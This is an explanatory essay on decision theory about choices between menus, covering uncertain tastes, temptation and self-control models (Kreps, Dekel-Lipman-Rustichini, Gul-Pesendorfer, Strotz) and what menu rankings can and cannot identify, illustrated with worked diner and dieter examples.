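# What choices between menus reveal about the mechanism behind behaviour: uncertain tastes, temptation and self-control

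## What is a choice between menus, and what would it mean to identify a mechanism from it?

Decision theory studies how people choose and what an observer can infer about them from their choices. Most of it concerns choices of things, such as a meal, a job or a bet. A smaller branch concerns earlier choices, which determine what a person will later be able to choose from. Someone who picks a restaurant in the morning makes such a choice, as does a saver who opens an account that blocks withdrawals until a set date. In this branch, a *menu* is any set of options from which someone will later pick one.

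Theorists study choices between menus because they can reveal what the final choice from a menu may hide. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011), a survey of the field, describes a person who struggles to control his calories. At the table he orders the rich dish, as someone who simply loves rich food would, but unlike that person he avoids restaurants that serve it. Theorists also hope to learn from choices between menus *why* he avoids those restaurants, which is much harder and sometimes impossible.

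### The two stages

In this set-up, a person ranks menus in the morning, and this ranking is her *menu preference*. At lunchtime she picks one option from the menu she has. This is her *choice from the menu*, and it may vary from day to day. In his lecture notes *Preference for Commitment*, Dean (2017) stresses the assumption that temptation affects her only when she chooses from a menu, not when she chooses between menus. Without this assumption, we could not treat the morning ranking as her considered view of lunch.

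A person with settled tastes and no temptations ranks menus in the morning by the best option on each and ignores the rest, so extra options never make a menu worse for her. In Dean's example, one restaurant serves fish and burgers and another serves burgers and salad. Someone who likes fish best picks the first, someone who likes salad best picks the second, and someone who likes burgers best doesn't care which.

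Theorists therefore look for these departures. If a person strictly prefers a menu to a smaller one contained in it, she has a *preference for flexibility*. The fish lover has this preference in a trivial way, since she prefers a menu of fish and burgers to one of burgers alone. It is more informative when a person strictly prefers a menu to each of its options alone, because someone sure of her future taste would never do so. If a person instead strictly prefers the smaller menu, she has a *preference for commitment*, and something on the larger menu must bother her.

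The commitment side of the subject is older. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, began with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to bind him. He argued that a person who foresees abandoning her plan can either remove options in advance or choose a plan that allows for her later disobedience. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made menus the objects of preference and showed that someone who values larger menus acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, replaced menus of plain options with menus of gambles, which allowed them to identify the future tastes that Kreps's data had left undetermined. (In a later corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues had to strengthen the axioms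 behind two of the paper's three main results.) A few months after the original paper, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, used the same framework for a person who may resist temptation but loses some utility in doing so.

### One-item menus, and a lunch with two explanations

If the menu is {salad}, she eats salad at lunchtime, with no burger there to tempt her. Her ranking of one-item menus therefore shows what she wants before she is tempted. The *commitment utility* u represents this ranking. A second utility, the *temptation utility* v, measures how strongly each option tempts her at the moment of choice. Gul and Pesendorfer recover v by varying the tempting option on a menu and tracking how much the menu's value changes, since v can't be identified from any single menu.

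Take a person with these numbers, invented for illustration:

| | u (commitment) | v (temptation) |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 4 | 0 |
| Burger | 0 | 1 |

In the morning she ranks {salad} above {salad, burger}, and {salad, burger} above {burger}. Why would she?

Perhaps she gives in only on some days, ordering the salad when the craving is weak and the burger when it is strong. In the morning she cannot tell which sort of day it will be, so the two-item menu is a gamble between the lunch she wants and the lunch she doesn't. That is worse than getting the salad for certain and better than getting the burger for certain.

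Or perhaps she will order the salad every time, but resisting the burger will take effort and spoil some of the pleasure. That also puts the two-item menu somewhere in the middle of her ranking. *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment designed to look for people who would pay to remove an option they are never going to take. The temptation was a story to read during a tedious task.

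Gul and Pesendorfer take the ranking as the mark of self-control, because someone who succumbs would choose the burger from {salad, burger} anyway and so would find that menu no better than {burger}. This reasoning holds for a person *certain* to succumb, but not for one who succumbs only sometimes. Gul and Pesendorfer knew that temptation might be random, and mention a diner who faces a fifty-fifty gamble over what she will choose. They set the possibility aside to stay close to the standard model. That is reasonable, but it means the self-control reading rests partly on a modelling choice and not on the ranking alone.

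### Why the options are lotteries

A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as salad with probability ½ and burger with probability ½. A plain salad is the lottery that gives salad for certain. An *expected utility* function values a lottery by averaging over its outcomes. If p and q are two lotteries and λ is a probability, then

u(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λu(p) + (1 − λ)u(q).

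With the numbers above, the half-and-half lottery has a commitment utility of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

A ranking places {salad, burger} between {salad} and {burger} but doesn't show how close it is to either. Lotteries can measure this. A one-item menu containing a lottery that gives salad with probability p and burger otherwise is worth 4p to her. As p rises from zero, at some point she will find that menu exactly as good as {salad, burger}. If this happens at p = 0.9, the burger's presence hardly bothers her, whereas at p = 0.1 she regards the two-item menu as nearly as bad as a burger for certain.

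The scale remains arbitrary, as with temperature. Multiplying all four numbers in the table by ten changes no ranking. Dekel and colleagues point out that utility for gambles is never determined more precisely than this, and that this is harmless because economists' standard measure of risk aversion is the same on every permitted scale.

Dekel and colleagues concede that menus of lotteries over food are artificial. But they reply that a diner cares more about spices, temperature and texture than about the name of the dish, and that ordering a dish is already a gamble on those qualities. Lotteries are also easy to create.

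All this requires an assumption called *independence*. If she prefers menu A to menu B, she must also prefer a mixture of A with a third menu C to the same mixture of B with C. This relies partly on the ordinary idea that a chance of C, present either way, shouldn't change how she ranks A and B. It also relies on an odder idea about timing. In the formal model, the coin that decides between the menus lands *after* she has made her lunchtime plans, so Gul and Pesendorfer have to assume that she doesn't care whether the uncertainty resolves before or after she chooses, though someone who hates suspense might well care.

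### What a representation theorem proves

A *representation* is a formula that reproduces a person's ranking or pattern of choice, as if the person had computed the formula. *What are axiomatizations good for?* describes a representation theorem as connecting a decision rule that contains theoretical concepts, such as utility, with conditions on presumably observable data.

The untempted diner provides the simplest case. Suppose her menu preference is complete and free of cycles, has no sudden jumps, and satisfies independence. Suppose also that whenever she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, adding all of B's options to A leaves A exactly as good as it was. Then there is an expected utility function u such that every menu is worth as much as its best option:

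value of A = the highest u(p) among the options p in A.

Conversely, anyone who values menus by this formula meets the conditions. An observer can therefore test the formula by checking how a person ranks menus, without seeing a utility. The salad eater fails the test. She prefers {salad} to {burger}, so by the formula, adding the burger to {salad} should change nothing, yet she strictly prefers {salad} to {salad, burger}. No choice of u makes the best-option formula fit her rankings.

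People can pass the test without computing anything. A woman who copies her restaurant choices from a friend will satisfy the conditions whenever the friend does, even if she has no utility function in her head. The theorem shows only that people who satisfy the conditions choose as if they were using the formula. Dekel and colleagues compare their result with that of Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 that someone with sufficiently orderly preferences over bets acts as if she assigned probabilities to events. Theorists do not normally ask whether she really does so. Dekel and colleagues say they are agnostic about their own formula, which might be "quite literally correct" as a description of what the person foresees, or might only reproduce her choices.

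Many theorists stop there, but *How Not to Do Decision Theory* (2010) argues that the goals of the theory are prediction and understanding, and that a model's interpretation bears on whether and how to use it. This seems right for the salad eater. Her ranking fits one formula in which she eats burgers on bad days and another in which she never eats them, and anyone buying food for her would want to know which is true.

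### How identification fails

Data *identify* a model when they are compatible with only that model, or with only one set of values for its parts, ignoring harmless changes of scale. Data can fail to identify a model in three ways, and more data of the same kind will fix only one of them.

The problem that can be fixed is having too little data. Suppose the observer knows only that the salad eater prefers {salad} to {salad, burger}. She could be certain to give in to the burger, or she could always resist it. If the observer also learns that she prefers {salad, burger} to {burger}, that rules out the first possibility, because a woman certain to give in would be indifferent between those two menus.

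Sometimes, though, a single model fits with many different values of its parts, and no further question of the same kind will narrow them down. Dekel and colleagues give a neat example. There are three dishes, A, B and C, and a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. In Kreps's model she expects one of several tastes to turn up at lunchtime, and a menu's value is the sum, over these tastes, of the utility of the best dish under each. Here are two accounts of what her possible tastes are:

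| Dish | Account one: three tastes | Account two: three tastes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Under the first account, menus with one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. Under the second, they are worth 3, 5 and 6. Both accounts rank the menus in the order she reported. Three dishes make only seven menus, so the observer already has all the possible data of this kind. Yet the two accounts have no taste in common, because every taste in the first has a tie between two of the dishes and no taste in the second has any ties.

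We can distinguish the two accounts by using lotteries. Start with a menu containing A and a coin toss between B and C, then add a coin toss between A and B. On account one, the menu is worth 5 before and after the addition. On account two, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because the second taste values the new toss at 1.5 and everything else on the menu at 1. So we only need to ask whether she prefers the menu with the new toss. Dekel and colleagues proved that, with lotteries available, the set of future tastes is essentially unique, provided that each taste follows expected utility.

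Even then, Ahn and Sarver (2013) note in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, the ranking of menus does not determine how likely she thinks each taste is or how strongly she would feel it. Only probability times strength enters the sum, so two equally likely tastes of strength 2 give the same ranking as they would if the first had probability ¼ and strength 4 and the second had probability ¾ and strength 4/3.

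The remaining failure could affect the salad eater's two stories. Two models are *observationally equivalent* for a kind of data when they make exactly the same predictions about it. Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, compared two models. In the first, the later self gives in to whatever temptation strikes, and the strength of the temptation is uncertain. In the second, she compromises, and resisting temptation lowers her utility. They proved that any menu preference that fits the resistance model also fits a suitably chosen version of the giving-in model, so an observer could not tell the two apart from menu rankings alone, however many they collected.

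Their paper contains a result that looks at first like good news. Within the family of giving-in models, a menu preference is "consistent with at most one". But that uniqueness holds only inside the family. An observer who assumes that people give in will find exactly one account of how they do, and can come away quite confident, while a costly-resistance model fits every ranking equally well. (Once the temptation itself may be uncertain, in fact, infinitely many costly-resistance models fit if any does.)

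Two models with identical predictions might be one model in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses Zynda's observation in 2000 that preferences which fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities also fit another formula, in which degrees of belief are not probabilities. It is hard to say whether those two formulas describe different minds. The question is easier for the salad eater, because her two stories agree only about the morning. At lunchtime, she sometimes eats a burger in one story and eats salad every day in the other.

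## What does a preference for larger menus reveal about uncertain tastes?

The theory of menus began with a diner who, unlike the salad eater, wants a longer menu. She has to book a restaurant weeks ahead and wants both steak and salad on the menu because she doesn't know which she will feel like eating. She prefers {steak, salad} to {steak} and also to {salad}. Someone sure of her future taste would not have both preferences. Kreps worked out what conditions a ranking of menus must meet for an observer to be able to describe it as the ranking of someone with uncertain tastes.

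### Kreps's two conditions

Kreps used menus of plain dishes from a finite list. Apart from a complete ranking without cycles, he needed two conditions:

1. Adding options never makes a menu worse.
2. If adding some options to menu A brings nothing, then adding them to any menu that contains A brings nothing either.

The first condition excludes anyone who wants to avoid temptation. For the second, suppose the diner sees no point in adding soup to {salad}. If she cares only about what she will eat, she must like salad at least as much as soup in every mood she thinks possible. Adding soup to {salad, steak} is then pointless too, because salad is still available. This argument assumes that she picks only one dish from a menu. If she could order both soup and steak, soup might be worth adding.

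Kreps's theorem is that anyone who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu A by

V(A) = Σₛ max U(b, s), taking the maximum over the dishes b in A.

Here s runs through the tastes, and U(b, s) is the utility of dish b under taste s.

The proof that such surprisingly weak conditions are enough can be quite short. We make any menu *full* by adding every dish that would not improve it. For each full menu, we define a taste that gives zero utility to every dish on it and the same positive utility to every dish off it. A menu therefore gets positive utility from that taste unless all its dishes are on the full menu. We choose these positive numbers by starting with the best full menus and working down. Any larger full menu that contains the current one must be strictly better, because otherwise its extra dishes would already have been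 added, so its number has already been chosen. The current menu's own number is still free, and we can make it large enough to put the menu's total below those of all better menus and equal to those of menus ranked equal to it.

For the diner who likes {steak} and {salad} equally and {steak, salad} more, this recipe produces a taste for salad, a taste for steak, and a taste that is indifferent between them, which we can drop. These tastes are just a way of recording her preferences between menus, although they sound like a description of her. The recipe would produce tastes for anyone who met the two conditions, whatever her reasons, and each taste would have only two levels of liking.

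The previous section described a person who simply prefers longer menus, and two lists of three tastes that both reproduce her ranking. Dekel and colleagues point out that combining the two lists gives a third list, of six tastes, that also reproduces it. This makes it hard to say that one person is more uncertain than another, since a person with three possible tastes and a person with six could rank every menu identically.

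The observer can't even tell how she combines the tastes. Dekel and colleagues take dishes A, B and C, with utilities (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) under three tastes. Suppose she multiplies a menu's best utilities under the first two tastes and then adds its best utility under the third. Each dish alone is worth 3, {A, B} is worth 5, the other two pairs are worth 4, and the full menu is worth 6. If the dishes instead have utilities (3, 0, 4), (0, 3, 4) and (1, 1, 5), and she adds the best utilities under all three tastes, each dish alone is worth 7, {A, B} is worth 10, the other two pairs are worth 9, and the full menu is worth 11. Both methods rank the menus in the same order.

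### What lotteries add

Dekel and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by putting lotteries on the menus. If the ranking also satisfies continuity and independence, and larger menus are never worse, then the person values a menu of lotteries as if by

V(A) = Σₛ μ(s) max Uₛ(p), taking the maximum over the lotteries p in A.

The number μ(s) is the probability she assigns to taste s, and Uₛ is her expected utility function if she turns out to have that taste. There is now only one possible list of tastes.

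The argument represents each lottery over three dishes as a point in a triangle with a dish at each corner. Someone with an expected utility function is indifferent along straight, parallel lines across the triangle, so a taste amounts to a direction in which lotteries get better. If two observers propose different lists of tastes for the same person, we can test the lists with a menu drawn as a region of the triangle that has a straight edge facing each taste on either list. Pushing out the edge for a taste that appears on only one list adds a thin sliver of new lotteries. Under that taste, the new menu contains something better than before, but under every other taste, the best available lottery is exactly as good as it was. The list with the extra taste therefore implies that she prefers the larger menu, while the other implies that she is indifferent, so her ranking of the two menus shows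 which list is wrong.

This lets us compare people. Suppose that whenever extra options matter to Ann, they also matter to Beth. Dekel and colleagues proved that Beth's list of tastes must then contain all of Ann's, so we can reasonably call Beth more uncertain.

The list is unique only if the observer assumes that every taste follows expected utility, and so has straight indifference lines. Dekel and colleagues mention in a footnote that their most general formula will list several tastes for a person who is certain of her one future taste, if that taste has curved indifference lines of a certain kind.

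### Rare strong cravings and frequent mild ones

Even a unique list of tastes doesn't tell us how likely the diner thinks each one is, since menu rankings reveal only probability times strength. Here are two accounts of her, with invented numbers:

| | Account one | Account two |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a steak mood | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Utility of steak, salad in that mood | 6, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Probability of a salad mood | 1/2 | 3/4 |
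| Utility of steak, salad in that mood | 0, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Value of {steak} | 3 | 3 |
| Value of {salad} | 3 | 3 |
| Value of {steak, salad} | 6 | 6 |
| How often she orders steak from {steak, salad} | half the time | a quarter of the time |

Account two lowers the probability of the steak mood from 1/2 to 1/4 and doubles its utilities. It raises the probability of the salad mood from 1/2 to 3/4 and multiplies its utilities by 2/3. In each mood, the product of probability and utility is unchanged, so the two accounts assign the same value to every menu of lotteries, and choices between menus cannot distinguish them.

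A restaurant deciding how much steak to buy would want to know whether the diner has an ordinary liking for steak on half her visits or a strong craving for it on a quarter of them.

Probabilities are usually easier to recover from choices than they are in the menu model. If someone prefers to win a prize when it rains rather than when it is dry, we infer that she thinks rain is more likely. The inference relies on the prize being worth the same to her in both kinds of weather. Dekel and colleagues explain that the menu model has no such constant worth, because a person wants flexibility only if the worth of the options changes with her mood.

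### Ways to recover the probabilities

Dekel and colleagues suggested adding something whose value doesn't depend on the mood, such as money. Suppose the diner's utility is the sum of a part for food, which varies with her mood, and a part for money, which doesn't. Suppose she is also offered a one-dollar voucher that is valid only for steak. In a salad mood she still orders salad and doesn't use the voucher, so it is worth one dollar times the probability of a steak mood. She should value it as much as a 50% chance of a dollar off anything on account one, and a 25% chance on account two. Schenone (2016), in *Identifying subjective beliefs in subjective state space models*, proved that an assumption of this kind is enough to identify the probabilities.

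The assumption could easily fail. If she tends to crave steak on payday, when an extra dollar means less to her, she will value the voucher at less than the probability of a steak mood. An observer who trusted the method would therefore underestimate that probability.

Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, uses public events instead. His example is a retailer who signs a supply contract before she knows whether demand will be high or low. Only she will observe demand, but everybody will see an index of consumer confidence, so the contract can let her choose from one range of quantities if confidence is high and another if it is low. Sadowski studies choices between such contracts, which assign a menu to each public event.

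Suppose the public event is the weather, with cold and warm days equally common, and the diner expects to be in the mood for steak with probability 3/4 on a cold day and 1/4 on a warm one. The observer doesn't know these probabilities, but can ask her to compare restaurants that sometimes run out of steak and serve salad instead. Some give her a slightly better chance of getting the steak she orders on cold days, and others on warm days. She will regard one extra percentage point on cold days as worth three on warm days. How much she enjoys steak when she is in the mood for it cancels out of this comparison, so the observer learns that she is three times as likely to be in that mood on cold days.

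The same question about salad shows that salad moods are three times as likely on warm days. These two facts are enough. Write b for the probability of a steak mood on a warm day, so that it is 3b on a cold day. The probabilities of a salad mood are then 1 − b and 1 − 3b, and the first must be three times the second:

1 − b = 3(1 − 3b), which gives b = 1/4.

The earlier rescaling no longer works. If we double the utilities in the steak mood and multiply those in the salad mood by 2/3, we have to multiply the probability of a salad mood by 3/2 on every kind of day. On warm days it would rise from 3/4 to 9/8, which is impossible.

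The method works only if the weather is informative about her mood, since otherwise every ratio would be one and the observer would learn nothing. There must also be enough kinds of weather. Sadowski proved that the number of tastes must equal the number of linearly independent sets of probabilities that the public events produce, so two kinds of day can separate at most two tastes. The observer also needs to know how likely each kind of weather is, from records or further choices. Sadowski shows how to infer this from choices if the person ranks some simple prizes, such as a dollar and nothing, the same way in all weather.

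The more worrying assumption is that the weather changes how *likely* a steak mood is but not how much she enjoys steak when in one. Suppose instead that she has steak moods on half of all days, whether cold or warm. Steak in a steak mood is worth 9 to her when it is cold and 3 when it is warm, while salad in a salad mood is worth 3 when it is cold and 9 when it is warm. The other dish is always worth 0. Multiplying each utility by its probability gives the same products as before, when the preferred dish was worth 6 in either mood, so she makes all the same choices between restaurants. But she now orders steak half the time in any weather, instead of three quarters of the time on cold days and a quarter on warm ones.

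No choice between contracts can refute the assumption that public events change only the probabilities of tastes and not their strengths. Sadowski proved that any ranking that fits a formula in which events change both also fits one in which they change only the probabilities. He warns that such assumptions stop being harmless once someone uses the recovered probabilities to forecast what a person will choose. I think he is right to worry about this, because forecasting was the main reason for wanting the probabilities.

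Krishna and Sadowski (2014), in *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility*, study someone who chooses repeatedly and can give up consumption today for better prospects later. Those prospects play the role that money plays in the voucher example. If a passing mood changes what she wants tonight but not the value of her later opportunities, we can infer from her trades between tonight and later how likely each mood is. They use the same choices to identify how much she discounts the future. The method works less well for moods that last or make her impatient.

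All these methods use only choices made in advance, whereas Ahn and Sarver identify the probabilities by also using the person's later choices from the menu.

### Other reasons to want a longer menu

So far the diner has wanted flexibility because her tastes may change. She might instead know her tastes but expect to learn something about the food. Suppose she always wants whichever dish is fresher, and the waiter will tell her which that is before she orders. She will value {steak, salad} above either dish alone, just as she would if her tastes were uncertain. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) treats uncertain tastes and expected information as two separate sources of the value of flexibility. Her preference between lists of dishes doesn't, on its own, show which source is responsible.

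Or she may know that something could change her mind without being able to list what. Economists call these possibilities *unforeseen contingencies*. Kreps reinterpreted his model along these lines in 1992, and this reading was the main motivation for Dekel and colleagues. They reason that she only has to consider the ways she might come to rank the dishes, which she can do without imagining the events themselves if she knows what all the dishes are. Nehring (1999) gives a similar reading of the desire for flexibility in a model where events determine which menu a person gets.

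This solution is odd because, if she can foresee every way she might rank the dishes, it isn't clear that anything important remains unforeseen. Dekel and colleagues leave the question open. They think the most promising next step is to drop the assumption that she knows every available action, since real surprises often involve options that nobody had thought of.

Kraus and Sagi (1999) start from a person who can't yet compare some of her future options. Because she also wants her earlier and later choices to be consistent, she values keeping options open. This is different from expecting to want steak with probability one half, because she has no hidden ranking to be unsure about. Asking her for the probability would therefore be misleading.

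The remaining possibility is that she values freedom of choice for itself. A voter who would pick the same candidate from any list may still object to a ballot that names only that candidate.

A crude version of this view, which equates freedom with the number of options, satisfies all of Kreps's conditions. The person who prefers longer menus could be counting options in this way, although Dekel and colleagues use her to make a different point. Lotteries can distinguish her from someone with uncertain tastes. Suppose the menu {steak, salad} gains a third option, a coin toss between the two. Someone who counts options thinks the menu has improved, but in the model of uncertain tastes it hasn't, because whatever the diner's mood, the coin toss is no better than the dish she likes more.

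But a more sensible lover of freedom would care about how *different* the options are, and lotteries don't expose her. Describe each steak-and-salad lottery by p, its probability of steak, and suppose she values a menu by its range, the highest p minus the lowest. She doesn't care what she eats. Compare her with the uncertain diner of account one, who values a menu at

½ × 6 × (highest p) + ½ × 6 × (1 − lowest p) = 3 + 3 × (highest p − lowest p).

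This increases exactly when the range does, so the two women rank all menus of these lotteries the same way. One expects to order steak half the time, while the other may intend to order it every time and just like having the salad available.

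## What does a preference for smaller menus reveal about temptation?

Nobody whose preferences meet Kreps's conditions would pay to remove an option from a menu. The salad eater might, because she prefers {salad} to {salad, burger}. The two basic models of such preferences both use her commitment utility u and her temptation utility v, but she can resist temptation in only one of them.

In the *Strotz model* she can't. Her later self picks the option with the highest v, and if several options tie, it picks the one among them with the highest u. She foresees this in the morning and values a menu by what she will end up eating:

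V(A) = the highest u(p) among the options p in A that maximise v.

With the salad eater's numbers (u = 4 and v = 0 for salad, u = 0 and v = 1 for the burger), {salad, burger} is worth 0, the same as {burger}, which doesn't fit her ranking.

The *self-control model* of Gul and Pesendorfer lets her resist at a cost:

V(A) = max [u(p) + v(p)] − max v(q), taking both maxima over the options in A.

We can read this as a choice in which she loses utility equal to the gap in v between the most tempting option on the menu and the option she picks. She chooses p to maximise u(p) minus this loss, which amounts to maximising u + v. The salad scores 4 + 0 and the burger 0 + 1, so she orders the salad. Resisting the burger lowers her utility by 1, so the menu is worth 4 − 1 = 3. If the burger's temptation were 6 instead of 1, she would eat it. There would then be no gap in v, and the menu would be worth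 the burger's u, which is 0.

The size of v matters in the self-control model, whereas only v's ranking of lotteries matters in the Strotz model. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a self-control ranking of menus determines u and v up to a common change of scale, provided that neither function is constant and that v's ranking of lotteries is neither the same as u's nor its exact reverse.

A person's desire for smaller menus is a poor guide to her self-control. In the self-control model, she wants to shrink a menu whenever none of the options she thinks best is also among the most tempting. Multiplying the temptation utility v by ten doesn't change which menus she wants to shrink, but it makes her give in to many temptations that she used to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer therefore measure the desire for commitment and the degree of self-control separately, and show that the two can vary independently.

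The claim that she will order whatever maximises u + v is also an interpretation, though a natural one, because her morning ranking covers only menus, not what she orders from them. To support it, Gul and Pesendorfer suppose that she can also rank pairs of a menu and a choice from it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that no choice could reveal such a ranking in full. If she would pick the first of three dishes on a menu, nothing she does will show whether she would rather have picked the second or the third from that menu.

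### Set betweenness

Gul and Pesendorfer's main condition is *set betweenness*. It requires that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, they like the menu combining both no more than A and no less than B.

The argument for it assumes that an option she doesn't choose can harm her only by being the most tempting one on the menu, and can never help her. Suppose she would choose x from the merged menu, and y is its most tempting option. The original menu that contains x is at least as good as the merged one, because she can choose x there and face no more temptation. The original menu that contains y is no better than the merged one, because anything she could choose there is also on the merged menu, where y is still the greatest temptation. She therefore ranks the merged menu between the two original menus.

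Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a complete, cycle-free ranking fits the self-control formula exactly when it satisfies continuity, independence and set betweenness. With a weaker continuity condition, the ranking fits either the self-control model or the Strotz model. Both models include the untempted diner as a special case.

A step in their proof shows how much set betweenness assumes. For each dish on a finite menu, some partner makes the worst two-item menu with it. Let m be the value of the best of these worst pairs. Every pair containing the dish whose worst pair has value m is worth at least m. Merging those pairs gives the full menu, so by set betweenness the full menu is worth at least m. Every dish also belongs to some pair worth m or less, and merging those pairs gives the full menu again, so it is worth at most m. Any finite menu is therefore exactly as good as some pair of dishes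 on it, and only the dish she eats and the dish that tempts her most affect its value.

### Why values jump in the Strotz model

The weaker continuity condition is necessary because a tiny change to a menu can change what a Strotz diner eats. Suppose plain rice has u = 0 and v = −1, so the salad eater doesn't want it and finds it less tempting than salad. A lottery that gives a burger with probability p and rice otherwise has u = 0 and v = 2p − 1. If p is exactly 0.5, the lottery tempts her exactly as much as salad does. She breaks the tie in favour of salad, so a menu of salad and this lottery is worth 4. If p rises to 0.501, she takes the lottery and the menu is worth 0.

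In the self-control model, raising p from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the menu's value only from 4 to 3.998, but the drop gets larger as temptation gets stronger. If we multiply v by 1,000, the menu is worth 2 at p = 0.501. If we multiply v by 3,000, she gives in and the menu is worth 0. The Strotz model is the limit as the multiplier grows. This also explains the generous rule for ties, because resisting an option that is no more tempting than the salad doesn't lower the menu's value, however large the multiplier.

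A finite list of answers can never establish that someone has *no* self-control, because for any finite list of finite menus, a large enough multiplier makes the self-control formula give exactly the Strotz values. The distinction matters little, however, since both models then imply that she gives in on every menu on the list.

### Two snacks can be worse than one

Some ordinary dieters violate set betweenness. Suppose a dieter wants to eat broccoli, with u = 4, and thinks chocolate and crisps are equally bad, with u = 0. At lunchtime she will crave one of the two snacks, each with probability ½. If the snack she craves is on the menu, she eats it, and otherwise she eats the broccoli. The menus {broccoli, chocolate} and {broccoli, crisps} are then worth 2 each. Set betweenness implies that the merged menu should also be worth 2, but it is worth 0 because it always contains the snack she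 craves.

Dekel and colleagues, who give an example of this kind, point out that she might instead resist both snacks every time and find two harder to resist than one. Suppose each snack tempts her with strength 2, and she has to pay for resisting each separately:

| Menu | Gives in to a random craving | Resists two temptations at once |
|---|---|---|
| {broccoli} | 4 | 4 |
| {broccoli, chocolate} | 2 | 2 |
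| {broccoli, crisps} | 2 | 2 |
| {broccoli, chocolate, crisps} | 0 | 0 |
| {chocolate} or {crisps} | 0 | 0 |
| {chocolate, crisps} | 0 | −2 |

She always eats a snack from the three-item menu on one account and never does on the other. Only the last row distinguishes the two accounts. A woman who faces both temptations would rather be handed either snack than choose between them, because taking one means resisting the other. Dekel and colleagues find it odd that someone who gives in should still suffer the strain of self-control, though they suggest that she might feel guilty or torn about which temptation to give in to.

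Set betweenness can also fail because the merged menu is better than both originals. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe a case with this structure. Suppose a dieter thinks soup and salad equally good (u = 4) and ice cream and hot pudding equally bad (u = 0). On cold days she is drawn most to soup, then pudding, then salad, then ice cream. On hot days she is drawn most to salad, then ice cream, then soup, then pudding. If hot and cold days are equally likely and she always gives in, {soup, ice cream} is worth 2, because she eats the ice cream on hot days. {Salad, pudding} is also worth 2, because she eats the pudding on cold days. If all four dishes are available, she eats soup on cold days and salad on hot ones, so the menu is worth 4. She prefers the longer menu although she is certain about what is good for her.

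### Weaker conditions for temptation

Dekel and colleagues wanted conditions that would include all these dieters and exclude people with other motives. Their first condition, *desire for commitment*, requires every menu to contain an item that is at least as good on its own as the whole menu. The soup-and-salad dieter satisfies it, because {soup} is worth 4 and no menu is worth more. The steak-or-salad diner of the previous section violates it, because she prefers {steak, salad} to either dish alone.

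Their other condition concerns compromises. Suppose broccoli, frozen yoghurt and ice cream have commitment utilities of 4, 3 and 0 and temptation utilities of 0, 4 and 6. On half the days the dieter isn't tempted and eats what she thinks best. On the other half she follows the self-control model. The menu {broccoli, ice cream} is worth 2 to her, because on tempted days she eats the ice cream. Adding yoghurt raises the value to 2.5, because on tempted days she settles for yoghurt.

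Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't accommodate this dieter. She also prefers {broccoli, yoghurt}, which is worth 3.5, to {yoghurt}, which is worth 3. If she were certain of her temptation, this preference would mean she always chose broccoli over yoghurt, so adding yoghurt to a menu with broccoli could only add temptation.

Dekel and colleagues argue that if adding yoghurt improves a dieter's menu, she must sometimes choose it. She then sometimes breaks her diet, so she should strictly prefer {broccoli} to the menu with yoghurt added. She should also sometimes choose yoghurt when she has fewer alternatives, so she should also strictly prefer {broccoli} to {broccoli, yoghurt}. They call this condition *approximate improvements are chosen*, because it also covers options that are arbitrarily close to improving the menu.

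Suppose the ranking already fits a finite sum of best-option terms, some added and some subtracted. Dekel and colleagues proved that these two conditions then hold exactly when the person ranks menus as if by

V(A) = Σᵢ qᵢ max [u(p) − cᵢ(p, A)], taking each maximum over the options p in A.

Here qᵢ is the probability of a day of type i, and cᵢ is the cost of resisting all the temptations she faces on such a day. Her wants, represented by u, are the same every day.

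Set betweenness has two halves. If merging two menus never produces a menu better than both, the ranking fits a version of the model in which the person knows which temptations she will face, though there may be several. If merging never produces a menu worse than both, and desire for commitment holds, the ranking fits a version with a single temptation of uncertain strength.

An observer can't always tell whether a person faces several temptations at once or one chosen at random. Lipman and Pesendorfer give an example with two temptations, v₁ and v₂, and a commitment utility equal to v₂ − 3v₁. In one account, the person feels both temptations every day. In the other, she feels only one each day, at double the strength, with v₁ and v₂ equally likely. Any given menu has the same value under both accounts. Her choice from it is also the same, because on every kind of day she picks whatever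 maximises v₂ − v₁.

### Can menu choices separate uncertain tastes from temptation?

Choices between menus can distinguish pure uncertainty about tastes from pure temptation. Someone who is only uncertain about her tastes never finds a larger menu worse, so she likes every menu at least as much as any of its items alone. If she is only tempted, she has a desire for commitment, which means that every menu contains an item she likes at least as much alone as the whole menu. When both conditions hold, every menu is as good as its best item, so V(A) = max u(p), where p ranges over the items in menu A. The two classes therefore overlap only for someone who has settled tastes and no temptation.

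The argument takes two lines and doesn't need lotteries, but it tells us less about real people than it seems to, since many of them are probably both tempted and unsure what they want. Dekel and colleagues cover such mixtures with a more general formula. With two terms of each sign, it is

V(A) = max w₁ + max w₂ − max v₁ − max v₂, taking each maximum over the options in A.

Each w describes what the person chooses on one kind of day, and each v describes a temptation. On each day, w is the sum of what she wants and what tempts her, so we could recover her wants by subtracting that day's temptation from w. But we can't tell from the formula which temptation belongs to which day.

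Take the broccoli dieter who gives in to random cravings, and let each craving have strength 6:

| Dish | w₁ | w₂ | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chocolate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Crisps | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

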